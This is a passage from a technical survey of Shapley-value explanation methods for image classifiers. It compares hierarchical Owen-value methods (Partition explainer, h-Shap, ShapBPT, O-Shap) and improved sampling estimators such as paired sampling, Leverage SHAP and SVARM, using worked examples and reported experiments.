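| Regular blocks | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Blocks split along organ boundaries | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The regular blocks did best on overlap and worst on newly marked tissue. Brioso and colleagues warn against treating the overlap result as evidence that regular blocks are better, because some of them contained the tissue that the network was supposed to mark. Hiding such a block naturally destroys the overlap, but gives a doctor little information about which surrounding anatomy influenced the network.

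## Methods that divide the image into smaller and smaller regions

Smaller regions give a more detailed map but require more computation. Hierarchical methods avoid having to choose one size in advance. They score a few large regions, divide those that change the classifier's score, and repeat this with the pieces. On a photograph of a bird in the sky, such a method might use a handful of model runs on the sky and hundreds on the bird.

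The Partition explainer, h-Shap, ShapBPT and O-Shap all work this way but cut the image in different places. All except h-Shap are based on Owen values, which can differ from Shapley values even when there is no sampling error.

### Owen values

In 1977, Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to players who already belong to groups. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the calculation as two steps, both of which use Shapley's rule. The groups first share the total as if each were a single player, and then each group shares its part among its members.

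Averaging over only the orders that reveal each group without interruption gives the same values. If the ears (1) form one group in the cat example, and the face (2) and background (3) form the other, this rules out the orders (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2), in which the ears come between the face and the background.

| Order | Ears add | Face adds | Background adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
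| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values were 2.83, 4.83 and 0.33. As a formula, the Owen value of region $i$ in group $G$ is

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H}\;\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(g-|S|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(Q_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup S)\bigr]$$

Here $m$ is the number of groups and $g$ is the number of regions in $G$. $H$ runs over every set of groups that excludes $G$, and $Q_H$ contains all the regions in the groups in $H$. The regions in $G$ can be visible in any combination, but every other group is entirely visible or hidden.

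The calculation used every permitted order, so the gap between 3 and 2.83 is not noise, and repeating the calculation or adding model runs would give 3 again. López and Saboya (2009), in *On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values*, showed that averaging the Owen values over all groupings of the same form gives the Shapley values. With three regions, there are three ways to form one pair and leave one region alone.

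| Groups | Ears | Face | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears; face and background | 3 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Face; ears and background | 2.75 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Background; ears and face | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2.83 | 4.83 | 0.33 |

A hierarchical method uses only one grouping, so its result depends on that choice.

Shapley and Owen values differ only in how they split interactions among three or more regions. Both split an interaction between two regions equally, whether or not the two belong to the same group. In the cat example, Shapley's rule gives each region a third of the three-way interaction, while Owen's gives half to the ears and a quarter each to the face and the background. According to SHAP's documentation, the two values agree for linear models, which have no interactions.

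Owen values also satisfy different symmetry axioms from Shapley values. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) lists two, symmetry between members of one group and symmetry between whole groups. Interchangeable regions in different groups can therefore receive different values. If an image contains three identical crosses and any one of them is enough for a score of 1, each cross has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of the crosses form a group, those two have Owen values of 1/4 each and the third has 1/2.

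### Rectangular cuts: the Partition explainer

The shap library's Partition explainer computes Owen values on a tree of nested groups. A GitHub contributor notes that these are strictly called Winter values when the tree has more than one level of groups. For images, according to SHAP's documentation, the tree comes from axis-aligned splits. Each cut halves a rectangle across its longer side, until only single pixels remain.

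When the program cuts a block $T$ into $T_1$ and $T_2$, it scores each half with the other half hidden and again with it visible. Rashid and colleagues write this as a recursion. For a region $i$ in $T_1$,

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1)$$

where $Q$ is whatever is visible outside $T$. In the cat example, the first cut separates the ears from the rest. With the ears hidden, the face receives 3.5 and the background 0.5. With the ears visible, they receive 6 and 0. The averages are 4.75 and 0.25, as before.

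Each division takes two model runs and leaves four smaller tasks, since each half needs an explanation in two contexts. If $a(d)$ is the number of runs needed for $d$ levels of cuts, then $a(d)=4\,a(d-1)+2$, which gives

$$a(d)=\tfrac23\,(4^d-1)$$

plus two runs for the empty and complete images. With $n=2^d$ blocks, the cost is about $\tfrac23 n^2$. SHAP's *Exact explainer* gives the same quadratic growth for exact Owen values on a balanced tree. For 256 blocks, the formula gives 43,690 runs, fewer than Kernel SHAP needed merely to estimate the Shapley values of 196 patches.

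In practice, people use much smaller budgets. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 model runs, and the default in SHAP's *_partition.py* is 500. Dividing a whole image evenly into 16 blocks takes 170 runs, and dividing it into 32 takes 682. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 500 runs are therefore too few to divide the whole image evenly into blocks smaller than 56 by 56 pixels.

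For each waiting task, the program multiplies how much the block changes the score by the weight of that context in the average. It divides the block with the largest result first, to get finer detail where it matters. When the budget runs out, it spreads each undivided block's credit evenly over its pixels. SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes this as reasonable for images, where neighbouring pixels can sensibly share credit, but potentially undesirable for tables.

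This order can miss regions whose effects cancel. If one region in a block raises the score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the block as a whole doesn't change the score. The method then puts the block at the back of the queue and may give both regions a score of zero.

The program uses random numbers only to break ties, so repeated runs with a fixed baseline should give almost identical maps. A larger budget makes the map finer and brings it closer to the Owen values of the chosen tree rather than to Shapley values, which require a different estimator.

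### What an early cut can hide

In the earlier example of the four-patch cat picture, the score is 1 if at least three patches or the two eye patches are visible, and 0 otherwise. The left half contains patches A and B, and the right half contains C and D.

A tree that first separates left from right uses 12 of the 16 coalitions. It leaves out AC, AD, BC and BD, which each show one patch from each side. If the eyes are in A and C, the program never tests an image that shows only the two eyes, so it can't show that they are enough on their own.

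| | Each eye patch | Each other patch |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Owen value, eyes in different halves | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Owen value, eyes in the same half | 1/2 | 0 |

The classifier's rule is the same in all three rows, but moving the cut changes the eyes' rating from no more important than the other patches to the only important ones. Each Owen value in the table is exact, so more model runs would not remove this difference.

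With deeper trees, the restriction applies at every level. While the program examines one small block, everything on the other side of the first cut is either completely visible or completely hidden. In a landscape-format photograph, the first cut runs down the middle, often through the subject.

### Four quadrants at a time: h-Shap

Teneggi and colleagues designed h-Shap for classifiers that detect a concept, such as an infected cell, and return a positive answer if at least one part of the image contains it. Under this assumption, no part of a region without the concept can be relevant, so h-Shap can ignore the whole region.

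The program divides the image into four quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes $2^4=16$ model runs. It keeps each quadrant whose value exceeds a threshold, divides it into four again and continues until the pieces reach a minimum size. Finally, it gives the pieces it has found equal scores that add up to 1 and gives everything else a score of zero.

If $k$ of the $n$ smallest regions are relevant, the number of runs is at most

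$$16\,k\log_4 n$$

When one region among 1,024 is relevant, this method takes 80 runs, compared with almost 700,000 for exact Owen values on a binary tree. The number of runs grows as more regions become relevant, but dividing every quadrant down to the smallest size would take only 5,456.

The result is exact when the assumption holds for the smallest regions. All relevant regions are then interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of $1/k$, and the others contribute nothing. The equal scores in the last step match these values. If the program stops earlier, at blocks of $s$ regions, Teneggi and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between its map and the exact one is at least $1/\sqrt s$. For blocks of four regions, this lower bound is 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

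Because of the same step, the final map can't show that one relevant region matters more than another, or that a region lowers the score.

The assumption fails when the concept needs two separate regions. Suppose a classifier returns 1 only if the ears and the face are both visible, and these lie in different quadrants. In the first division, those two quadrants each receive 1/2, so the program divides both further. But when it divides the ears' quadrant, it hides everything outside that quadrant. Without the face, all 16 coalitions score 0 and no piece exceeds the threshold. The same happens in the face's quadrant, so the final map is empty, although the ears and the face each have a Shapley value of 1/2. The Partition explainer would find both, because it also examines each block with the other side visible.

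Teneggi and colleagues show a related failure on photographs of blood cells. With a minimum size of 5 by 5 pixels, the pieces become too small for the network to recognise a cell from any one of them, and the map fails. An object across the border between quadrants can also cause problems, so they suggest shifting the grid several times and averaging the maps.

They tested h-Shap on three tasks, each of which roughly fits the assumption:

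- Coloured shapes: a network detects whether an artificial image contains at least one cross. The test used 300 images with one cross and 300 with six.
- Malaria: a network detects a particular stage of the parasite in blood images of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels. The test used 112 images.
- Traffic lights: a network detects a green light in street scenes of 960 by 1,280 pixels. The test used 300 images.

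The F1 score, which penalises both missed pixels and wrongly highlighted ones, measured how well the highlighted pixels matched the known positions of the crosses, cells and lights. In all three tasks, h-Shap scored higher than the other Shapley-based methods, including the Partition explainer, and took between a tenth and a hundredth of the time. Grad-CAM was faster than h-Shap but less accurate. In a deletion example, h-Shap removed mostly crosses, while the other methods also removed irrelevant shapes.

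Real networks don't satisfy the assumption perfectly, so irrelevant areas often receive small positive scores. Setting the threshold at the 70th percentile of the scores at each level, rather than at zero, gave more accurate maps and shorter running times.

### Cuts that follow the image: ShapBPT

Rectangles rarely match the outline of an object, so the Partition explainer may need many cuts to separate a bird from the sky. ShapBPT keeps the Owen recursion and still divides important blocks first, but it replaces the rectangles with regions from a binary partition tree, a structure from image processing that follows colours and shapes.

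The program builds this tree from the bottom up. Starting with single pixels, it repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{colour range}^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

All three quantities describe the region that the merge would create, and the colour term is the sum of the squared ranges of the colour channels. Uniform, compact regions therefore merge early, and the area term keeps the tree reasonably balanced. Building the tree takes no model runs, so all of the available runs go to the explanation, which follows the tree from the top down.

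Rashid and colleagues tested the formula on 100 ImageNet photographs with 100 model runs each. They measured the overlap between the most important pixels and the object's true outline by dividing the shared area by the combined area. Removing the colour term reduced the best overlap by 24.4%, while removing the perimeter term reduced it by 3.8%.

For a balanced tree, the formula for the amount of computation is the same as before, with two runs per division. The tree saves computation because it needs fewer divisions to reach an object's outline, which assumes that pixels of similar colour in a compact area have similar Shapley values. A white cat on snow would probably be difficult, since the tree might merge parts of the cat with the background early. The order of division would then matter less, because the program can only divide the image where the tree allows it.

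The main experiments covered seven combinations of model and data, including a ResNet-50, two vision transformers, an object detector and a system that finds defects in hazelnuts. Each used between 274 and 621 images and budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. ShapBPT generally did better than rectangular cuts on overlap and on insertion and deletion tests. For the ResNet-50, rectangular cuts were slightly better on insertion but worse on deletion, and Grad-CAM's overlap was similar to ShapBPT's.

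One of the seven models was a simple formula whose score is the visible share of the object's pixels. Pixels don't interact in this formula, so the exact Shapley values are known to be zero for background pixels and the same positive number for every object pixel. A map's overlap with the object's outline therefore shows how well the map separates these two groups. ShapBPT did better than rectangular cuts at each budget. In a longer test with budgets up to 2,000, rectangular cuts needed far more runs to reach similar results.

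The test shows how quickly each tree finds an outline, but it can't reveal the errors that grouping causes on a real network, because Owen and Shapley values are identical when there are no interactions.

Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning to rank four explanations for each of four images by how helpful they were.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
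|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Rectangular cuts | 6% | 3.24 |

The advantage over rectangular cuts was clear ($p=0.00008$), but the differences from Grad-CAM ($p=0.079$) and LIME ($p=0.092$) were not significant at the 5% level. The analysis also treated the 80 rankings as independent, although each student supplied four. Participants said they liked the crisp maps with little noise, but such maps can still be wrong about the classifier, so the study measures appeal rather than accuracy.

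### Cuts that follow the classifier's scores: O-Shap

Colour alone doesn't show which parts of an image the classifier treats alike. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, therefore use the classifier to build the hierarchy. They require what they call the positive T-property, which means that if the classifier assigns a segment to a class, it must assign every larger segment containing it to the same class. For example, if it classifies a dog's face alone as a dog, it must do the same for the face with its surroundings. Rectangles don't guarantee this, because a larger rectangle may add enough clutter to change the classification.

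O-Shap first divides the image into small segments using Canny edge detection, a standard method for finding sharp changes in brightness. It then runs the classifier on each segment alone, with the rest of the image replaced by an average value, and merges neighbouring segments with similar scores. This usually gives four or five levels of segments, which O-Shap uses to compute Owen values.

Zhou and colleagues give a proof that this procedure satisfies the T-property, but it assumes that a merged segment scores the average of its parts. This assumption fails when segments interact. In the cat example, the ears score 2 and the face 4, but together they score 8, not the average of 3. Similar scores are also weak evidence that two segments belong together. If all three regions touch, the rule would merge the ears with the background first, because their scores of 2 and 1 are the closest.

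The Owen value also violates one of the axioms they give for it, which requires every region in a group to receive zero if the group as a whole never changes the score. If a group consists of a face that always adds 1 to the score and a background that always subtracts 1, the group as a whole changes nothing, but the two regions' Owen values are 1 and −1.

For a hierarchy with $n_l$ parts at level $l$, Zhou and colleagues put the cost at about

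$$2^{\,n_1+n_2+\dots+n_L}$$

The example has 50 regions in two groups, each with five subgroups of five regions. The formula gives $2^{12}=4{,}096$ runs instead of about $10^{15}$. Counting the permitted coalitions directly gives 9,724 runs to score all 50 regions, which is still far fewer than $10^{15}$.

Even with this saving, computing values for single pixels takes too many model runs. With five balanced levels, the formula gives about $10^{13}$ runs for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The reported time for a ResNet-50 was 2.52 seconds, so the tested version presumably stopped at larger segments or used a further approximation.

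On ImageNet photographs with object outlines, O-Shap had the best overlap but not the best agreement with bounding boxes. Higher is better for all four measures:

| Measure | SHAP | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Agreement with the bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| F1 score | 0.402 | 0.411 | 0.417 |

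The pointing game measures roughly how much of the map's total attribution lies on the object. Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap with rectangular cuts and SLIC superpixels only in example pictures, so these numbers don't isolate the benefit of the new hierarchy.

These methods were not always faster than SHAP. On a ResNet-50, h-Shap took 0.48 seconds and SHAP took 3.65, but on the smaller ResNet-18, O-Shap took 2.36 seconds and SHAP took 2.00. Zhou and colleagues say SHAP's time grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but in their measurements, going from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels made SHAP 2.6 times slower and O-Shap about ten times slower. SHAP probably ran with a limited budget, in which case its time need not grow exponentially.

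### What the experiments measured

| Method | Localisation | Insertion or deletion | Time | User study | Check against exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-Shap | Yes | Deletion | Yes | No | Proof under its assumption |
| ShapBPT | Yes | Both | Yes | 20 people | Only for a formula without interactions |
| O-Shap | Yes | No scores reported | Yes | No | No |

SHAP's guide to the Partition explainer demonstrates it on two photographs with 100 runs each and reports no accuracy measurements. Most of the numerical evidence about the explainer comes from researchers testing their own alternatives.

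All three papers rely heavily on localisation, which compares a map with the position of an object. If a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them, an accurate Shapley map should highlight the water and would therefore score poorly. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not rely on the marked object, so they added the simple formula.

The results also don't rank the methods. Rashid and colleagues left h-Shap out because it handles only yes-or-no games, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test ShapBPT. h-Shap did best in its own experiments but had lower overlap than SHAP in the O-Shap comparison, perhaps because ordinary photographs fit its assumption less well.

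None of the papers measured the gap between Owen and Shapley values on a real image network, although this is feasible for a coarse grid. With 16 patches, exact Owen values on a balanced binary tree require 172 model runs, and exact Shapley values require 65,536, which takes about a minute at 1,000 images a second.

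## Estimators that choose better sets of regions to test

The hierarchical methods need fewer model runs partly because they compute something other than the Shapley value. The estimators in this section still target the Shapley value but use their limited model runs on more useful coalitions. They use only simple averages or Kernel SHAP's additive formula, and differ in which coalitions they evaluate and how they weight the scores.

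### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling applies the definition of the Shapley value directly. The program draws a random order, reveals the regions one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. It repeats this with new orders and averages the changes for each region. With $n$ regions, each order takes $n-1$ model runs, not counting those on the empty and complete images. The estimates are unbiased and always add up to the correct total.

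In the cat example, the ears contribute 2, 2, 4, 4, 1 or 4, depending on the order, which gives a variance of 1.47. Averaging two independent orders halves the variance to 0.74. If the second order is instead the reverse of the first, the variance falls to 0.056.

| Order and its reverse | Ears add | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
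| 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 | 4 and 1 | 2.5 |

The ears alone are worth 2. Their interaction with the face is also worth 2, and whichever of the two regions appears later receives all of it. The ears appear after the face in exactly one of the two orders, so their average always includes half of this interaction, which is the correct share. The same applies to their interaction of −1 with the background, so the average is always $2+1-0.5=2.5$.

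The three-way interaction is worth 1 and goes to whichever region appears last. If the ears are first in one order, they are last in its reverse, so their average includes 0.5. If they are in the middle, it includes nothing. The exact share is 1/3, so the variance is

$$\tfrac23\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac13\right)^2+\tfrac13\left(0-\tfrac13\right)^2=\tfrac1{18}\approx0.056$$

This accounts for all of the remaining variance.

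Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two regions. The SHAP manual had stated this general result, but they could not find a proof. For 196 patches, the two orders would take 392 runs. Photographs probably contain many larger interactions, so the program still has to average over many pairs of orders.

Permutation sampling also keeps errors from spreading between parts of the image that don't interact. Suppose the patches of sky affect the score independently of the patches of the cat. Mayer and Wüthrich show that even a single order then gives the correct totals for the sky and the cat, although it may divide each total incorrectly among the patches. In their five-player game, where Kernel SHAP gave one of the two simple players the wrong value, one order and its reverse gave both players their exact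 values. The values for the other three players were far off, with one receiving 1.48 instead of 0.60, but their sum was correct.

In a ten-player game, Mayer and Wüthrich found that Kernel SHAP was more precise than permutation sampling once they adjusted for the number of model runs. A pair of orders in permutation sampling gave more precise estimates than a pair of coalitions in Kernel SHAP, but by their count the orders took 20 model runs and the coalitions took two.

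### Pairing each coalition with its complement

The order (1, 2, 3) gives the coalitions {1} and {1, 2}, and its reverse gives {3} and {2, 3}, so each coalition in one order has its complement in the other. Kernel SHAP can use the same idea without drawing complete orders. In paired sampling, which Covert and Lee proposed, the program also evaluates the complement of every coalition it draws.

Let $\bar S$ be the complement of $S$. Because the coefficients must have the correct total, the score of $\bar S$ also provides a target for the sum of the coefficients in $S$. The fit uses the average of the two targets:

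$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)\bigr)+\bigl(v(N)-v(\bar S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For the ears, the targets are again 2 and 4, so every pair that isolates the ears gives 3. Without pairing, the sample may contain unequal numbers of 2s and 4s by chance. With 100 draws in the cat example, pairing reduces the typical error per region from about 0.12 to about 0.03.

The formula also shows why pairing is exact when interactions involve at most two regions, which Mayer and Wüthrich also proved in 2025. The first target includes only interactions entirely inside $S$, while the second includes every interaction with at least one region in $S$. Their average therefore counts interactions inside $S$ fully and those between a region in $S$ and a region outside it by half. Shapley values also split each pairwise interaction equally between its two regions, so the exact values match every average. Any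 $n-1$ pairs that determine the coefficients therefore give the exact values.

A three-way interaction with one member in $S$ also counts half, but that member's exact share is a third, so the ears' target is 3 instead of 2.83.

The general benefit of pairing is harder to prove. Covert and Lee compared $k$ pairs with $2k$ single coalitions, which take the same number of runs. For the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP, they proved that pairing does not increase the variance of the estimates if the game meets a condition on how the scores of complementary coalitions vary together, which not every game does. For all games, they could show only that pairing never increases the variance of the average score associated with each region, from which the estimates are calculated.

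Mayer and Wüthrich's result for the original version holds for every game, but it compares $k$ pairs with $k$ single coalitions. The paired estimate therefore uses twice as many runs, and the result doesn't show that pairing is worth the extra computation.

The experiments are more convincing. In the tests on the vision transformer, Kernel SHAP needed about two thirds fewer runs to match the explainer network when it used pairing. Musco and Witter tested their own estimator on tabular data and found that pairing reduced its squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

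### Only the odd part matters

Fumagalli and colleagues give a more general explanation of why pairing works. Any value function can be split into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}2,\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}2$$

The odd part changes sign when visible and hidden regions swap places, and the even part stays the same. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. For the cat, the split looks like this:

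| Visible regions | Cat score | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 1 (ears) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 (face) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | −3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1, 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 2, 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Applying the Shapley formula for the ears to the even part gives

$$\tfrac13(3-4)+\tfrac16(4.5-3)+\tfrac16(3-4.5)+\tfrac13(4-3)=0$$

and applying it to the odd part gives

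$$\tfrac13(-1+4)+\tfrac16(3.5-1)+\tfrac16(-1+3.5)+\tfrac13(4-1)=2.83$$

The even part always cancels in this way. Suppose region $i$ joins a coalition $S$, and let $T$ contain the remaining regions. In the even part, $S$ has the same value as $T$ with $i$ added, and $T$ has the same value as $S$ with $i$ added. What $i$ adds to $T$ is therefore the negative of what it adds to $S$. The Shapley formula gives both contributions the same weight, so they cancel.

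Without pairing, the sampled values of the even part usually don't balance, and the regression adjusts its coefficients to fit them. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with pairing, the regression splits into separate fits for the odd and even parts. The even part of Kernel SHAP's additive formula is a constant fixed by the empty and complete images, so the even part of the scores doesn't affect the coefficients.

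This also clarifies what a test that Mayer and Wüthrich suggest can show. If different sufficient sets of pairs give different estimates, some interactions involve more than two regions. Identical estimates don't rule out such interactions, although Mayer and Wüthrich state that they do. For example, suppose an image has four patches and scores 1 when an odd number of them are visible and 0 otherwise. This game has three-way and four-way interactions, but complementary coalitions always have equal scores. Its odd part is therefore zero, so paired Kernel SHAP gives every patch the correct value of zero for any sufficient set of pairs.

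Fumagalli and colleagues also warn that pairing isn't guaranteed to beat independent draws. If a model outputs 1 when at least two of three patches are visible and 0 otherwise, a coalition's score always determines its complement's, so the second run in each pair provides no new information. Pairing then roughly doubles the variance for a given budget. Real classifiers are unlikely to be this regular, and the experiments above suggest that pairing is a sensible default.

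### Leverage SHAP

Pairing does not determine how often to draw coalitions of each size. Musco and Witter describe Kernel SHAP's emphasis on very small and very large coalitions as heuristic. They instead sample coalitions using leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a single observation can influence a regression.

A coalition's influence depends on its kernel weight and on how clearly it distinguishes some regions from others. For a coalition of size $s$, the second factor is proportional to $s(n-s)$ and is largest when half the regions are visible. This cancels the $s(n-s)$ in the denominator of the kernel, which leaves the leverage score:

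$$\ell(S)=\frac{1}{\binom ns}$$

The scores of all coalitions of any given size therefore add up to 1. To sample by leverage score, the program picks a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability and then picks a random coalition of that size. The Shapley formula also weights all sizes equally.

With 196 patches, about 1% of the draws show or hide exactly one patch, compared with 17% in Kernel SHAP. Coalitions of exactly 98 patches make up 0.51% of the draws instead of 0.17%. The regression then weights each sampled coalition in proportion to $1/(s(n-s))$ to correct for the different sampling frequencies. In the cat example, the two methods are identical because the only partial coalitions have one or two regions.

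Leverage SHAP also evaluates each coalition along with its complement and never evaluates the same coalition twice. With the shap library's automatic budget for 196 patches, it would evaluate about 12 or 13 coalitions of each size, whereas the library uses 392 runs just for single patches and their complements.

Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted sum of squared misfits is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible sum if the expected number of runs is

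$$m=O\!\left(n\log\frac n\delta+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)$$

For the Shapley values themselves, this means

$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

Here $\gamma$ compares the size of the misfits with the differences between regions that the exact Shapley values capture. It is about 0.23 in the cat example, but it is large when the interactions are strong or when the regions have similar Shapley values, and the guarantee is then weak. As with the guarantee for Kernel SHAP, a user can't evaluate the bound in practice. The guarantee doesn't directly cover the released software, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of leaving it to chance. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds in that case, but have not proved it.

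They tested the method on eight tabular datasets, using decision-tree models whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute. These are the average squared errors for five of the datasets, divided by the squared size of the exact values, with a budget of ten runs per column:

| Dataset | Plain Kernel SHAP | shap library's version | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
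| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.0042 |
| Independent | 0.027 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Across all eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the library's version. But the library's version, which also uses pairing and avoids repeating coalitions, already achieves most of the improvement over plain Kernel SHAP. On Communities, those two changes cut the error by a factor of about five, and Leverage SHAP cut it by a further factor of 1.7. Leverage SHAP also did at least as well as the other two methods when moderate noise affected the scores, as might happen when random photographs fill in the hidden regions, but none of these tests used images.

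### Using every score for every region

A marginal contribution compares two scores and gives information about only one region. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, avoid such comparisons by writing the Shapley value as the difference between two averages:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,v(S\cup\{i\})-\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,v(S)$$

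Here $w_S$ is the usual Shapley weight. The first sum is the average score when region $i$ is visible, and the second is the average when it is hidden. For the ears, these are 5 and 2.17, and their difference is again 2.83.

Every region is either visible or hidden in each coalition, so one score can contribute to every region's estimate. Wang and Jia named this principle maximum sample reuse (MSR) when they applied it to the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition the same weight. In the plain version for Shapley values, the program multiplies each score by a correction for how often it draws that kind of coalition. It then adds the result to the estimates of the visible regions and subtracts a corresponding amount from those of the hidden regions.

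According to Fumagalli and colleagues, this estimator is equivalent to unbiased Kernel SHAP, and it has the same weakness. If every coalition scored 1, no region would affect the score and all Shapley values would be zero. But a sample of single coalitions would rarely have the right balance of cases where a region is visible and cases where it is hidden, so the estimates would differ from zero.

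SVARM, the first method that Kolpaczki and colleagues propose, solves this problem by keeping two averages for each region. It alternates between two ways of drawing coalitions, using one to update the "visible" averages of the regions in the coalition and the other to update the "hidden" averages of the regions outside it. The sampling probabilities give each average the correct Shapley weights. If all scores are 1, both averages are 1, and their difference is exactly zero.

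Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the variance of a region's estimate is at most

$$\frac{2H_n}{T-2n}\left(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2\right)$$

Here, $T$ is the budget, $2n$ runs go to an initial phase that gives every average a first score, and $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ grows about as fast as $\log n$. $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances of the scores with the region visible and hidden. The corresponding factor for permutation sampling is about $n/T$, so SVARM's dependence on the number of regions looks much better.

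However, the two factors multiply different variances. Permutation sampling uses the variance of the region's marginal contributions, which is 1.47 for the ears. SVARM uses the variances of the scores themselves, which are 9 with the ears visible and 3.47 with them hidden. A marginal contribution is the difference between two scores with the same surroundings, so much of their variation cancels. With 196 patches, SVARM's bound beats permutation sampling only if the variance of a patch's marginal contributions is more than about 6% of $\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2$. A patch of plain sky that barely affects the score probably falls below that threshold.

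### Sorting coalitions by size

Much of the variation in scores may come from the number of visible regions, since a nearly complete cat usually scores higher than a few fragments. Stratified sampling removes this source of variation by calculating a separate average for each coalition size and combining the averages. Older methods did this with marginal contributions, while Stratified SVARM does it with the "visible" and "hidden" averages, and every coalition it draws updates one average for each region.

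With the ears visible, the cat scores are 2 for one region, 8 or 2 for two regions, and 8 for all three. Their variance is 9, but the average variance among sets of the same size is 3. With the ears hidden, grouping the sets by size reduces the variance from 3.47 to 0.75.

Stratified SVARM calculates the averages for the smallest and largest coalitions exactly, then needs at least one score for each of the other averages. For 196 patches, this initial phase takes 2,509 runs, slightly more than the shap library's automatic budget. A variant, S-SVARM+, skips the phase that collects these first scores and avoids evaluating the same coalition twice.

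Kolpaczki and colleagues tested the methods on a ResNet-18 image classifier, with each image divided into 14 superpixels. This gives 16,384 coalitions, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. S-SVARM+ and Kernel SHAP performed similarly to each other and clearly better than the other methods, including unbiased Kernel SHAP. In artificial games with many more players, the stratified methods were significantly better than Kernel SHAP, but those games behave very differently from an image classifier.

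### Correcting the weights of sampled coalitions

When Kernel SHAP draws the same coalition several times, it usually evaluates the coalition once and uses the number of draws as its weight in the regression. These counts are partly random, so two coalitions with the same probability of being drawn may receive weights of 1 and 3.

Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Sampling Strategy in KernelSHAP*, replace the counts with a formula. Let $p_S$ be the probability of drawing coalition $S$ and $L$ the total number of draws, including repeats and complements. With pairing, the new weight is proportional to

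$$\frac{2p_S}{1-(1-2p_S)^{L/2}}$$

The denominator is the probability that the sample contains $S$ or its complement. Apart from a constant factor, the result is the average number of times the pair would be drawn, given that it appears. The correction therefore removes random variation from the counts without changing their average.

Using the original kernel weight for each sampled coalition can give very poor estimates when the sample is small. With 196 patches, the kernel weight of a one-patch coalition is about $10^{57}$ times that of a 98-patch coalition, so the 98-patch coalition would have almost no effect on the regression. With 2,440 draws, the corrected weights differ by a factor of only 1.6, because they account for the enormous number of undrawn coalitions that each sampled 98-patch coalition has to represent.

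Olsen and Jullum compared these and several related weights on simulated and real data, and report that their methods made estimates significantly more accurate. They also found that the corrections can improve the shap library's own sampling. The benefit may be smaller for images divided into many patches. With 196 patches and 2,440 draws, almost all repeats occur among coalitions that show only one patch or hide only one, whereas in a table with ten columns most coalitions could appear several times.

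### When stratified methods beat Kernel SHAP

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) compared many of these estimators on 100 games in their paper *shapiq*. They could measure the errors directly because the shapiq software library supplies exact values for these games. They also checked how well each estimator identified the five most important players.

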